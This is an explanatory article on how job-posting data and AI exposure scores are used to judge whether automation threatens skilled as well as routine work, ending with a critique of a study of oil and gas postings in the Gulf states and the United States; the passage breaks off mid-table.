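# Does automation threaten high-skilled jobs as well as routine ones? The evidence from job postings

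## Skilled work, routine work and job postings

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. For most of the computer age, economists expected it to replace routine work, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules, and to spare work that requires judgement and a long education. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, has put that expectation in doubt. A joint study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposure to generative AI is higher in advanced economies, particularly in clerical and professional occupations, according to a summary by the development partnership eTrade for all. Many researchers have since turned to job postings, which are plentiful and recent and, unlike payroll records, describe the work.

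A payroll clerk works out wages and deductions under rules already written by the company and the tax authorities. A reservoir engineer estimates how much oil a field can yield and how best to get it out. My Next Move's *Petroleum Engineers*, a US government careers profile, lists reservoir engineer among the job titles for petroleum engineers and gives a bachelor's degree or more as the usual requirement. On the older view, software replaces the clerk and gives the engineer better tools. If AI can also do much of the engineer's work, employers may want fewer engineers, and both the number of engineering jobs they advertise and the duties they list should change.

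### Occupations, tasks and skills

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, distinguishes tasks from skills. A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as computing a week's wages. A skill is a worker's capability for doing various tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them before they take over all of them.

The clerk's job includes both routine and skilled work. O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists 21 tasks. Most are rule-based, such as verifying hours, computing deductions and balancing the reports at the end of each pay period. But clerks also keep up with changes in tax law, advise managers on benefit plans and train staff to use the timekeeping system. *Petroleum Engineers* lists 23 tasks, mostly skilled ones such as simulating reservoirs and judging whether a drilling site will be profitable. Engineers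 also maintain records of drilling and production, which is close to clerical work.

"Skilled" and "routine" describe different things. A high-skilled occupation normally requires a degree or long training, as engineering, management and medicine do. (Some researchers sort jobs by pay or years of experience instead, which gives a somewhat different set.) "Routine" describes a task, whoever does it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, classed record-keeping and calculation as routine tasks that computers would take over, and medical diagnosis and legal writing as nonroutine tasks that computers would help people do. They also classed truck driving and janitorial work as nonroutine, though neither needs a degree, because nobody could then write down the rules for steering through traffic or cleaning a cluttered room.

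Work that people find tedious may still be hard to automate, and this has caused problems for researchers. Autor recalls that he and a colleague wrote a question for a 2008 survey about how much of the working day people spent on short, repetitive tasks. Food service workers, cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks did, and transport workers reported more. The researchers wanted to identify work a computer could do, but these workers were reporting how tedious their jobs were.

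Even when a machine can do a task, an employer may not buy it. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots to build cars in Japan but used far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. Exposure, a score for how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, also doesn't show what employers will do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures it as the share of an occupation's tasks on which a language model cuts the time needed by at least half. A clerk who finishes the payroll in half the time may lose the job or may spend the saved time on other work. A high score is therefore compatible with both what economists call substitution, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, and complementary use, in which it helps the worker do the task.

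### O*NET, the database of tasks

Lists like those for the clerk and the engineer come from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that go with each occupation. Its current release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. O*NET also sorts occupations into "job zones" by the education, experience and training they need, which researchers can use as a ready-made measure of skill. O*NET's staff draw on surveys of job holders, occupational experts, analysts' ratings, employers' postings and, increasingly, machine learning.

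The database has one task list per occupation, so a reservoir engineer and a drilling engineer share a profile, as do an engineer at a large oil company and one at a firm of ten people. The database also changes slowly. Its developers publish updates every quarter, but this year's main release revised 208 occupations, about a fifth of the total. Autor regards this static view as a serious handicap, since the theory is about tasks moving between people and machines. Job postings partly avoid this problem because employers rewrite them whenever they hire.

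### How an advertisement becomes data

A typical posting for a reservoir engineer gives the job title, employer, location and date, followed by the duties, the skills and software the employer wants, the degree and years of experience required, and sometimes the pay. O'Kane, in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, counts more than 30 million postings a year in the United States. That is too many for a researcher to read, so most US studies use data bought from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass. Its US collection holds more than 435 million postings since 2010, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

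Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company collects job postings. Programs called spiders copy advertisements from job boards and company websites, drawing on over 220,000 current and past sources. Employers often advertise one job on several sites, so the company removes duplicates in two steps. Each spider skips advertisements it has already collected from its own site. A second check compares title, company and location across sites and treats any match within 60 days as the same posting. Together these steps remove up to 80% of the advertisements collected. Because of the 60-day window, Lightcast would count one advertisement as six postings if Google ran it every day for a year on different sites.

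Software then turns the text into as many as 70 coded fields. Lightcast assigns an occupation using rules its staff have written, and uses a machine-learning model only if no rule fits. The company recodes its entire history of postings every four weeks, so when it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could search for that skill in postings from years before. Because of this recoding, two researchers who download the same year's postings at different times may get slightly different counts.

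Some studies count newly posted jobs and others count active ones, which include advertisements from earlier months that are still online. Lightcast keeps an advertisement active for at most 120 days. If employers stopped recruiting engineers, the count of new postings would drop immediately, while the active count could take four months to reach zero.

### Postings, vacancies, hires and employment

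A posting is an advertisement, and Lightcast itself warns that it is not the same as a vacancy. Official US figures on vacancies come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics questions a sample of employers and does not use online listings. The bureau counts a job as open only if, on the last business day of the month, the position exists and has work to be done, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

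Suppose an oil company advertises for a reservoir engineer on 3 March. The advertisement is a posting, and the job also counts as a vacancy if it is still unfilled on the last business day of March. If an engineer accepts the offer in early April, the vacancy ends then, even though she has not started. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*, she becomes a hire in the month she joins the payroll, and she enters the employment count with the first pay period that includes the 12th of a month. If the company had found someone to start on 20 March, the survey would have recorded a hire and no vacancy.

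The number of job postings can differ from the number of openings, hires or people employed. InContext's *What do job openings tell us about our economy?* notes that one advertisement may stand for several openings, and that employers with high turnover collect résumés even when they have no opening. Other employers never advertise online. Openings and hires can also move in opposite directions. In April 2026, openings rose to 7.6 million while the hires rate slipped to 3.2%, according to official survey figures reported in ZipRecruiter's *April Job Openings Surge to Near Two-Year High, But Hiring Pulls Back*. Postings are even less closely tied to employment, because many are meant to replace people who have left. If fewer engineers quit, companies will advertise fewer engineering jobs while employing just as many engineers.

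### Two ways for the demand for work to change

Employers can change how many jobs of each kind they want, which economists call extensive change, or the work inside each job, which they call intensive change.

If 80% of clerks' tasks and 20% of engineers' tasks are routine, then 100 postings split evenly between the two jobs are 50% routine on average. If employers switch to 30 clerks and 70 engineers without changing the duties of either job, the average falls to 38%, which is extensive change. If they instead keep the even split but drop some calculation from the clerks' duties, so that only 60% of a clerk's tasks are routine, the average falls to 40%. This is intensive change, and it would not be visible in a simple count of postings.

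Task changes within occupations can be large. Autor and colleagues estimated that their task model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of this came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. Autor later thought it reasonable to assume that task changes within occupations tend to move in the same direction as shifts in employment between occupations. If so, a fixed task list would only understate how much work is changing.

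*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) scores the tasks in 750 million Chinese job advertisements for exposure to language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the end of 2023, the average score fell by 0.012, or about 3%. It would have risen by 0.012 if the mix of occupations had stayed the same. The change in the mix therefore lowered the average by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that. Employers were moving away from exposed occupations, while advertisements within occupations became slightly more exposed on average. Both changes were small, but the overall average alone would wrongly suggest that exposure fell within occupations.

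### How an event study works

Counting job postings before and after a new technology arrives is not enough to measure its effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced generative AI to a mass audience, in November 2022. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US job openings had peaked at 12.3 million that March and had fallen to 10.6 million by November. They stood at 6.55 million in December 2025. A before-and-after comparison would make ChatGPT look responsible for a decline that began eight months before its release.

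An event study compares two groups in each period before and after an event. The researcher sorts occupations into more and less exposed, uses the gap between their postings in the last quarter before the event as the baseline, and measures how much the gap in every other quarter differs from it. A slump that affects both groups equally doesn't change the gap.

The result means little unless the gap between exposed occupations and the rest stays near zero in the quarters before the event, then opens and stays open afterwards. If exposed occupations were already losing 2% a quarter relative to the rest, a further 2% a quarter after the event would only continue the old trend. Economists call such an early divergence a pre-trend. A dip of one quarter after the event could be noise or a few delayed hiring rounds.

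Even a clear pattern in a chart can mislead if something else affected the exposed occupations at about the same time, such as a downturn in the technology industry, where many exposed jobs are. Researchers therefore try to compare occupations that are otherwise similar. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (2026), Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry. In a World Bank working paper based on 285 million US postings, Liu, Wang and Yu compared occupations with similar overall exposure but a different risk of substitution, to separate replacement from complementary use.

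### A relative fall and an absolute one

What an event study measures is a difference between groups, and news reports often turn it into a decline. Suppose postings for exposed occupations go from 100 to 110 while postings for all others go from 100 to 125. Dividing 110 by 125 gives 0.88, so the exposed group has fallen 12% relative to the rest, although employers are advertising more of those jobs than before. Quite different labour markets produce the same figure:

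| Labour market | Exposed postings | Other postings | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 100 to 110 | 100 to 125 | −12% |
| Flat apart from the exposed group | 100 to 88 | 100 to 100 | −12% |
| Shrinking | 100 to 66 | 100 to 75 | −12% |

Dodini and Smith report that Texas postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to those for less exposed ones, by 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. These figures compare occupations that differ by ten percentage points in the share of tasks that AI can automate.

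AI can also change the number of postings in the comparison group. If exposed jobs and other jobs each start with 100 postings, and employers shift ten from the first group to the second, the groups end up with 90 and 110. Postings for exposed jobs have then fallen 18% relative to the others, nearly twice their actual fall of 10%, even though the total number of postings has not changed.

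## How jobs are scored for automation risk

An event study needs a ranking of occupations by exposure to automation, and the choice of ranking can change the result. Economists and AI researchers have produced such rankings for more than twenty years. The early ones put payroll clerks near the top and engineers near the bottom. Recent ones still rank clerical work high, but they rank many professional jobs about as high, and most manual work has dropped to the bottom.

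### The routine-task hypothesis

In 2003, Autor and colleagues classified a task as routine if a programmer could write down rules for doing it, and as nonroutine otherwise. By this definition, reading a handwritten cheque counted as nonroutine, even though most adults do it without thinking.

Their model of the economy combines routine and nonroutine work:

output = (R + C)^(1 − a) × N^a

R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, N is nonroutine work, which only people can do, and a is a number between 0 and 1. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it. A clerk who only calculates then cannot earn more than the price of the computing that would do the same work, and some clerks move to nonroutine jobs. Engineers gain because each has more calculations to draw on. If a is 0.5 and total routine work (R + C) quadruples, an extra hour of nonroutine work becomes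 worth twice as much.

To test the model, the researchers combined task ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the forerunner of O*NET, with census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998. They set the average for each type of task at 50 in 1960. By 1998 the average had risen to 58.7 for nonroutine analysis and to 62.2 for work such as managing and persuading people, while it had fallen to 44.4 for routine mental work. The shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. It was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and it appeared among workers at every level of education. More schooling alone would not produce that pattern, so the evidence for this period is fairly strong.

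The 2003 paper predicts rising demand for educated workers. Other economists used the same reasoning to predict that computers would reduce the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale and spare those at both ends, which they call hollowing-out or polarisation of the labour market. Clerical and factory jobs involve many routine tasks and used to pay middling wages, whereas cleaning pays badly but is hard to program. The paper's own data support this prediction only for the upper half of the pay scale. Nonroutine manual work also fell, from 50 to 41.3, although nearly all of that fall came before 1990.

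The hypothesis depends on what software could do at the time, so the engineer's job was safe from automation only as long as software had the same limits. Autor and colleagues noted that very few programs could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, had so far played little part in the spread of computers.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

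Ten years later, machine learning had begun to do tasks for which nobody had written the rules. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. (A journal published the paper four years later, as Frey and Osborne (2017).)

Frey and Osborne (2013) began with 70 occupations they felt confident they could classify. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and labelled it 1 if the best available equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They then took nine O*NET ratings of things that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to the labels for the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability that each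 of the 702 occupations in the study could be automated.

The researchers trained the program on half of the 70 jobs and had it predict their judgements on the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This tests whether their judgements were consistent, but not whether they were correct.

Payroll clerks had an automation probability of 0.97, petroleum engineers 0.16, lawyers 0.035 and physicians 0.004. Heavy truck drivers, whose work Autor and colleagues had thought hard to automate, got 0.79. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. Pay and education both fell as the probability rose, so Frey and Osborne expected computers to start replacing mainly low-paid workers rather than middle-paid ones. But some skilled jobs were also at high risk. Frey and Osborne had hand-labelled accountants and auditors as automatable, and the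 program gave them 0.94.

Engineers and scientists scored low because their work calls for originality, and managers because theirs calls for social skill. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to match people at either within a decade or two. They cited an annual contest in which chat programs had never convinced the judges that they were human. Within ten years of their study, anyone with a browser could use software that wrote fluent prose and working code. Their assumption about originality and social skill has held up worse than any of their others, and most of the low scores for skilled jobs depend on it.

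Other economists objected to scoring whole occupations. In *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that jobs in high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. One payroll clerk may spend the day checking timesheets, while another spends half of it advising managers and training staff. After allowing for such differences between workers, the economists estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found that the same correction cut the US share from 38% to 9%.

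Frey and Osborne acknowledged part of this. They wrote that they were estimating what was technically possible, that they did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, and that their method missed cases where automating some tasks frees a worker for others. Even so, the correction is large enough that the 47% figure should not be read as a forecast of job losses.

### Scores built around AI

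Later researchers asked what AI in particular was good at. In 2020, Webb published a score that compares the text of patents with the text of job tasks. An occupation scores higher if its tasks resemble those that AI patents often describe, such as predicting the output of a machine. He made separate scores for robots, ordinary software and AI. Felten, Raj and Seamans instead linked areas of AI progress, such as language or image recognition, to the human abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. An advance in language software then raises the score of every job that needs reading and writing.

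The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who worked at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They rated tasks one by one and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time a person needs without loss of quality. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
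- E1: the model alone, through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2: the model alone falls short, but software built on top of it could at least halve the time. This label includes tasks that need image generation or recognition.

An occupation's main score, called beta, is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. E2 tasks count for half because they require extra investment.

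A hypothetical petroleum engineer has ten equally weighted tasks. Three are E1: drafting a well report, summarising technical papers and writing short scripts to clean up data. Four are E2, including forecasting production with a model connected to the company's records. The other three, such as inspecting equipment at the well, are E0. Beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if only E1 tasks counted and 0.7 if E2 tasks counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions, as a lower bound, a middle value and an upper bound.

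A beta of 0.5 does not mean that the employer could do without half of the engineer's time. Suppose each task takes a tenth of the week and AI exactly halves the time for those it can speed up. The three E1 tasks would free 15% of the week. If somebody built the software for the four E2 tasks, the total would be 35%.

Human raters and GPT-4 each applied the labels. Based on the human ratings, beta averages 0.06 in occupations that need little or no preparation, 0.26 in those that need a year or two, 0.47 in those that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 in those that need a master's degree or more. Better-paid occupations also tend to have higher scores.

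The change since 2013 is easiest to see in individual jobs. These are the five occupations with the highest beta by the human ratings, next to the probabilities that Frey and Osborne gave them:

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Beta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 83% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 81% |
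| Animal scientists | 6% | 78% |

One column gives the chance that a whole job could be automated, and the other gives a weighted share of tasks that AI could speed up, so only the rankings can be compared. Dishwashers and floor sanders moved the other way, from high to low. Frey and Osborne gave them 77% and 87%, but both now belong to the group whose beta averages 0.06.

Clerical work stayed near the top throughout. Frey and Osborne gave correspondence clerks an 86% probability of automation, and GPT-4's ratings give them an exposure score (beta) of 95%. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with older ones, exposure rose with the amount of routine mental work in a job and fell with both the amount of routine manual work and Webb's robot score. The new ranking therefore adds much skilled office work to the clerical work that economists already thought at risk, and drops the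 manual work.

Scores also vary among skilled jobs. Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored higher, while those that depend on science and critical thinking scored lower. A petroleum engineer's work includes all four, so knowing only that a job is skilled is a poor way to predict its score.

The ratings are rough. Human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time. The hired raters knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity came from. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a few odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

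The scores also date from 2023. Raters were told to imagine the models then available to the public, which were the GPT-3.5 family. Systems in 2026 are far stronger and can use other software to carry out long pieces of work. Some of the tools that were hypothetical under E2 now exist, and some tasks labeled E0 would probably get a higher label today. A study that uses the 2023 scores to explain postings in 2026 is therefore measuring exposure to much weaker technology.

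### Scores based on actual use

Anthropic scores occupations using data on how people use its AI system, Claude. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the score's three components: whether AI could in theory do most of a task, whether the task appears in a sample of real use, and whether people mostly hand the task over to AI or use it as a helper. Tasks that people hand over count for more. An occupation's score weights each task by the time workers spend on it and runs from 0 to 1.

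Each added condition can only lower the score. Suppose that only four of the hypothetical engineer's seven tasks that AI could speed up appear in the sample, and that people mostly hand over only two of those four to AI. A score that counted just those two would be 0.2, compared with a beta of 0.5.

Actual scores are even lower for most jobs. According to Liberty Street Economics, 40% of US workers work in occupations that score zero, and fewer than 10% work in occupations that score 0.4 or more. The New York economists treat a score of 0.2 as high. Dodini and Smith, who use the same measure for Texas, report that people use Claude to automate just under 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. Software developers and web designers score highest, and managers, clerical workers and editors are also near the top.

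Usage data is better than a rater's opinion for judging whether AI is cheap and reliable enough for real work. But a low score may mean that AI can't do the task, that it can but few people have tried it, or that people are using another company's product. Scores based on use will also rise as AI spreads, even if the technology doesn't improve.

### Nine models, one set of jobs

Researchers increasingly use language models to rate tasks, because a model can label thousands of them quickly. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested how much the ratings depend on the choice of model. They took 44 general work tasks from a national survey, such as reading long documents or solving problems, and paired each with 25 groups of occupations. Nine models rated all 1,100 combinations: five from OpenAI, three from Google and one called GLM 5.2.

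The rubric followed that of Eloundou and colleagues, with two changes. A task counted as exposed if the time saving was at least 25%, and a model assigned a probability to each label instead of choosing one, since a broad task like "problem solving" may be only partly exposed. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their own jobs, so two people with the same job title could get different scores.

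All nine models rated high-skilled jobs as more exposed than low-skilled ones. On a scale from 0 for the least exposed job to 100 for the most exposed, senior managers, professionals and technicians averaged 69. Junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers averaged 65. Skilled trades, personal services and sales averaged 29, and machine operators, elementary workers and customer service staff averaged 14. The gap between the upper two groups and the lower two was at least 31 points in every model's ratings. The difference between the upper two groups was small, and two models ranked them in the opposite order.

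The models disagreed widely about the level of exposure. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 was under 0.1% by one model's ratings and 38% by another's. Average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46, but many jobs scored just below 0.5, so slightly higher ratings would move a large number of them above it. When the researchers raised the required time saving from 25% to 50% for one model, the share of jobs above 0.5 dropped from 29% to 4%, while the order of the jobs barely changed. The ranking is therefore much more dependable than claims that a certain percentage of jobs is "highly exposed", which depend heavily on the rater and the cut-off.

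Two checks suggest that the ranking tracks actual AI use. Among workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, the predicted rate of reported AI use rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, while in the least exposed fifth it stayed below 10%. Tasks that the models rated as more exposed also made up a larger share of conversations with Claude. The models may still share a bias because they learned from the same public discussion about which jobs AI will change, and averaging the scores of nine models would not remove it.

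Newer models did not generally give higher ratings. The average rating fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three generations of Google's models, while the average for OpenAI's models rose and then fell back. So repeating the exercise with a 2026 model does not by itself produce scores that reflect the greater abilities of 2026 systems.

### What the disagreement does to estimates

Henseke and colleagues then used each model's exposure ranking to study pay and job advertisements. They compared occupations about a quarter of the way up the ranking with those about three-quarters of the way up.

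From 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in the more exposed occupations, relative to the less exposed, was about 2% lower than in 2022. The estimate was between 1.8% and 2.2% for all nine models. But relative pay in the more exposed occupations had already fallen by a similar amount between 2017–19 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The decline paused in 2023 and resumed in 2024, which would fit a gradual spread of AI, but the earlier decline makes it impossible to determine how much of the later one AI caused.

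The first estimate for new job advertisements was a relative fall of about 13% after 2022, and again all nine models showed a fall. But jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can help with (the correlation is 0.82), and hiring for them has had its own ups and downs since the pandemic. Adjusting for remote work changed the average estimate to a rise of about 10%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Seven models gave a statistically significant increase, and two gave a very small decrease.

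A researcher who used only one model could thus have reported either that exposed jobs gained postings or that nothing happened. The adjustment removes everything that exposure has in common with remote work, and the models disagree about the small differences between occupations that remain. This disagreement accounts for 98% of the uncertainty in the adjusted estimate for postings, compared with about 5% in the pay estimate. Nine models agreed on the unadjusted fall in postings, but that didn't make the estimate reliable, because all of their scores reflected remote work as well as AI.

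### Why exposure does not decide what happens to a job

Even a perfect score would not show whether employers want more or fewer people, because a job counts as exposed whether the technology would replace workers or help them do their work. These two uses are hard to tell apart in advance.

Liberty Street Economics points out that a single task may limit how far an occupation can be automated, even when AI can do most of the others. If a qualified engineer has to visit a well and take responsibility for its design, the company still needs engineers, but it may need fewer of them. If those visits and approvals take up a fifth of an engineer's week and AI does the rest, one engineer could do the work of five. Such a task keeps the occupation from disappearing, but how many people keep their jobs depends on how much work there is.

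The amount of work can grow when it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI halves the engineering hours that a reservoir study takes, and the price of a study halves too. If oil companies then order twice as many studies, total hours stay the same. If they order only 41% more, hours fall by 29%. If they order 2.8 times as many, hours rise by 40%. The exposure score is the same in all three cases because it is based on a list of tasks, which doesn't include how strongly customers respond to the price.

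In Britain, occupations that ranked high for exposure in 2017 tended to make up a larger share of employment by 2023–24, according to Henseke and colleagues. These occupations were already expanding when generative AI arrived, and most of their growth came before it was in wide use, so the growth is not evidence that AI creates such jobs.

Autor and Thompson argued in 2025 that automation also changes how much expertise the rest of a job requires, depending on which tasks are automated. If software does the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay tends to rise and fewer people qualify. Pay tends to fall when software does the expert tasks, because less skilled workers can then do the job. A payroll clerk who no longer computes deductions may spend the day on tax rules and benefit plans, and the employer may start asking for an accounting qualification. An engineer whose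 software builds the reservoir model and judges the prospects could be left collecting data and keeping records, which a technician can do for less.

Two occupations with the same score could therefore change in opposite ways, with one employing fewer, better-paid specialists and the other employing more people at lower pay. The duties and qualifications listed in job postings should reflect part of this difference, so some researchers now score individual postings instead of relying on one task list per occupation.

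## Oil and gas in the Gulf states and the United States

Oil companies employ geologists and reservoir engineers as well as machinists, drilling crews and records clerks, so their job postings cover most of the range from skilled to routine work. In *Evaluation of the trends in jobs and skill-sets using data analytics*, Alibasic, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used postings from the Gulf states and the United States to study which jobs and skills automation was displacing. They concluded that machines are most likely to replace low-skilled jobs, but that some high-skilled jobs may be at risk too.

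That may well be right, but the job postings provide very little evidence for it. Nearly all the evidence of change comes from O*NET, which rates each occupation across the whole US economy, and the researchers did not measure automation.

### The postings and how the researchers cleaned them

The researchers, most of them at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, copied 3,814 postings for jobs in six Gulf states and 3,787 for jobs in Texas, California, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. The postings date from July 2015 to June 2018. They also collected 404 syllabuses from oil and gas courses in the United Arab Emirates, to compare what employers wanted with what universities taught.

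This sample is small, with only about 105 US postings a month. TIPRO, a Texas trade association, counted 55,996 oil and gas postings across the country in November 2025, according to Rigzone's *Texas Upstream Employment, Job Postings Drop*. However, TIPRO defines the industry very broadly.

Employers use many different titles for the same job, so the researchers matched each posting to O*NET's standard list, which had 1,110 occupations in the version they used. They treated each occupation's description as one document and split it into words. Then they dropped filler such as "and" and "or", along with any word that appeared in more than 90% of the descriptions or in only 1% of them. They cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "working", "works" and "worker" all became "work". These steps reduced 12,964 words to 4,655 stems, the most frequent of which was "equip", from "equipment".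 They processed the postings and syllabuses in the same way.

Dropping rare words makes the data easier to handle, but it may also have removed some of the words that best identify an oil job. The one per cent cutoff is about 11 of the 1,110 descriptions, and a term like "wellbore" probably appears in fewer than that.

### Matching a posting to an occupation

Comparing the remaining words directly would miss many matches, because one employer writes "well" where another writes "borehole". Latent semantic indexing is a way round this. The researchers put the word counts in a table, X, with a row for each occupation and a column for each stem, and gave rarer words more weight. A standard mathematical operation then splits the table into three:

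X = L × S × Rᵀ

L describes each occupation by a set of hidden dimensions, R describes each word by the same dimensions, and S gives the importance of each dimension. The researchers kept the 300 most important dimensions, replacing 4,655 numbers with 300. Two words get similar numbers if they tend to appear alongside the same other words, even if they never appear together. Each posting also gets 300 numbers, calculated from its words.

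The similarity between a posting u and an occupation v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the two have the same mix of dimensions, however long the texts are, and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, engineering and record-keeping, and three occupations. A posting for a reservoir engineer scores 4 on engineering and 1 on record-keeping.

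| Occupation | Engineering | Record-keeping | Similarity to the posting | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum engineers | 3 | 1 | 0.997 | +0.79 |
| Mechanical engineers | 5 | 3 | 0.957 | +0.62 |
| Payroll clerks | 1 | 4 | 0.471 | −1.41 |

For petroleum engineers, the similarity is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1) divided by (√17 × √10), or 0.997. The last column is each similarity minus the average of the three (0.808), divided by their standard deviation (0.239). The researchers added up each occupation's rescaled scores over all the postings and called the total its demand weight.

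With 100 copies of this posting, petroleum engineers would have a weight of 79 and mechanical engineers a weight of 62, although none of the postings advertised for a mechanical engineer. The weight measures how closely the wording of the postings resembles an occupation's description, not how many jobs were advertised. Alibasic and colleagues treated it as a count of jobs when they inferred from the higher weight for mechanical engineers that the Gulf industry had more openings for them than for civil engineers. That may have been true, but it can't be established from the weights.

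### The topic model

The researchers repeated the matching with a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats every document as a mixture of topics, and every topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. For example, "drill", "well" and "pressure" might have high probabilities in one topic. The program infers the topics from words that occur together, so nobody has to define them beforehand.

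The researchers had to choose the number of topics. One rule of thumb is to divide the number of cells in the word table by the number that are not zero, which gives 1,110 × 4,655 / 121,472, or about 43. They also tried different numbers and measured how well the leading words of each topic went together, and 43 scored best.

To compare a posting with an occupation, they used the Hellinger distance between the two mixtures:

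H = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√p − √q)² ]

Here p and q are the shares of each topic in the posting and in the occupation. The similarity is 1 − H. If a posting is 80% drilling and 20% office work, its similarity is 1 to an occupation with the same mixture and 0.55 to one with the reverse mixture.

### Engineers, managers and anthropologists

The two methods gave very different pictures of the same postings. These are the five occupations with the highest weights by each method:

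| Rank | Gulf, semantic indexing | US, semantic indexing | Gulf, topic model | US, topic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architectural and engineering managers | Sales engineers | Hydrologists | Security managers |
| 2 | Mechanical engineers | Mechanical engineers | Geoscientists | Public relations specialists |
| 3 | Civil engineers | Sales representatives | Intelligence analysts | Business continuity planners |
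| 4 | Electrical engineers | First-line supervisors | Anthropologists | Industrial-organizational psychologists |
| 5 | Civil engineering technicians | Human resources specialists | Soil and water conservationists | Economists |

The methods' full top-ten lists share one occupation for the Gulf (petroleum engineers) and one for the United States (architectural and engineering managers).

Gulf oil companies are unlikely to have been short of anthropologists, or of curators, who ranked tenth. Alibasic and colleagues acknowledge these results as a shortcoming of the topic model and attribute them to general wording. O*NET's description of curators mentions planning, research projects, storage and budgets, which also appear in advertisements for oil jobs. The model has 43 topics for 1,110 occupations, or about one for every 26, so quite different jobs look alike.

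The researchers preferred semantic indexing, and its lists are more believable. Engineers dominate the Gulf list, while managers, sales staff and human resources staff are more prominent in the American one. Alibasic and colleagues suggest that Gulf employers see human resources as a cost. The lists may also differ because the websites they searched in each region carried different kinds of advertisement.

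To check the lists, the researchers asked people in an online questionnaire to mark each job title as "relevant" or "irrelevant" to oil and gas. Semantic indexing did better than the topic model, and all participants agreed that many of its occupations were relevant. This test is very easy to pass, because a random list of job titles from an oil company's staff directory would have done just as well. It also doesn't measure whether demand for a job is rising or falling, since mechanical engineers are relevant to the industry whether companies are hiring them or laying them off.

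The syllabuses are a better test, though the researchers didn't intend them as one. When the researchers matched them to O*NET by semantic indexing, the top three occupations were teachers of engineering, chemistry and psychology, and history teachers came eighth, although the courses were in oil and gas. The researchers explain that words like "course", "research" and "students" are common in both syllabuses and O*NET's descriptions of teaching jobs. They still concluded that the courses gave students general knowledge and too few of the specific skills that employers wanted. That conclusion is not well supported, because the matching picked up the type of document as well as its content.

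### Which skills rose and fell

Alibasic and colleagues call the rankings their extensive analysis, although the rankings show demand for jobs in one period, not how it changed. To study intensive change, meaning change in the content of jobs, they used O*NET's ratings of how important 128 skills, abilities and activities are in each of 954 occupations.

Many of these ratings are correlated. Occupations that need stamina usually need strength and coordination as well, so one "manual" factor can stand in for all three. The researchers grouped the ratings separately by factor analysis, which gave five factors, and by non-negative matrix factorisation, which used six. The second method approximates the whole table as the product of two smaller ones. The first scores each occupation on the six factors, and the second shows how much each skill contributes to each factor. Together the two smaller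 tables hold about 6,500 numbers, compared with 122,000 in the original.

They compared O*NET's 2008 ratings with those from 2015:

| Factor | Some of the skills in it | Change from 2008 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
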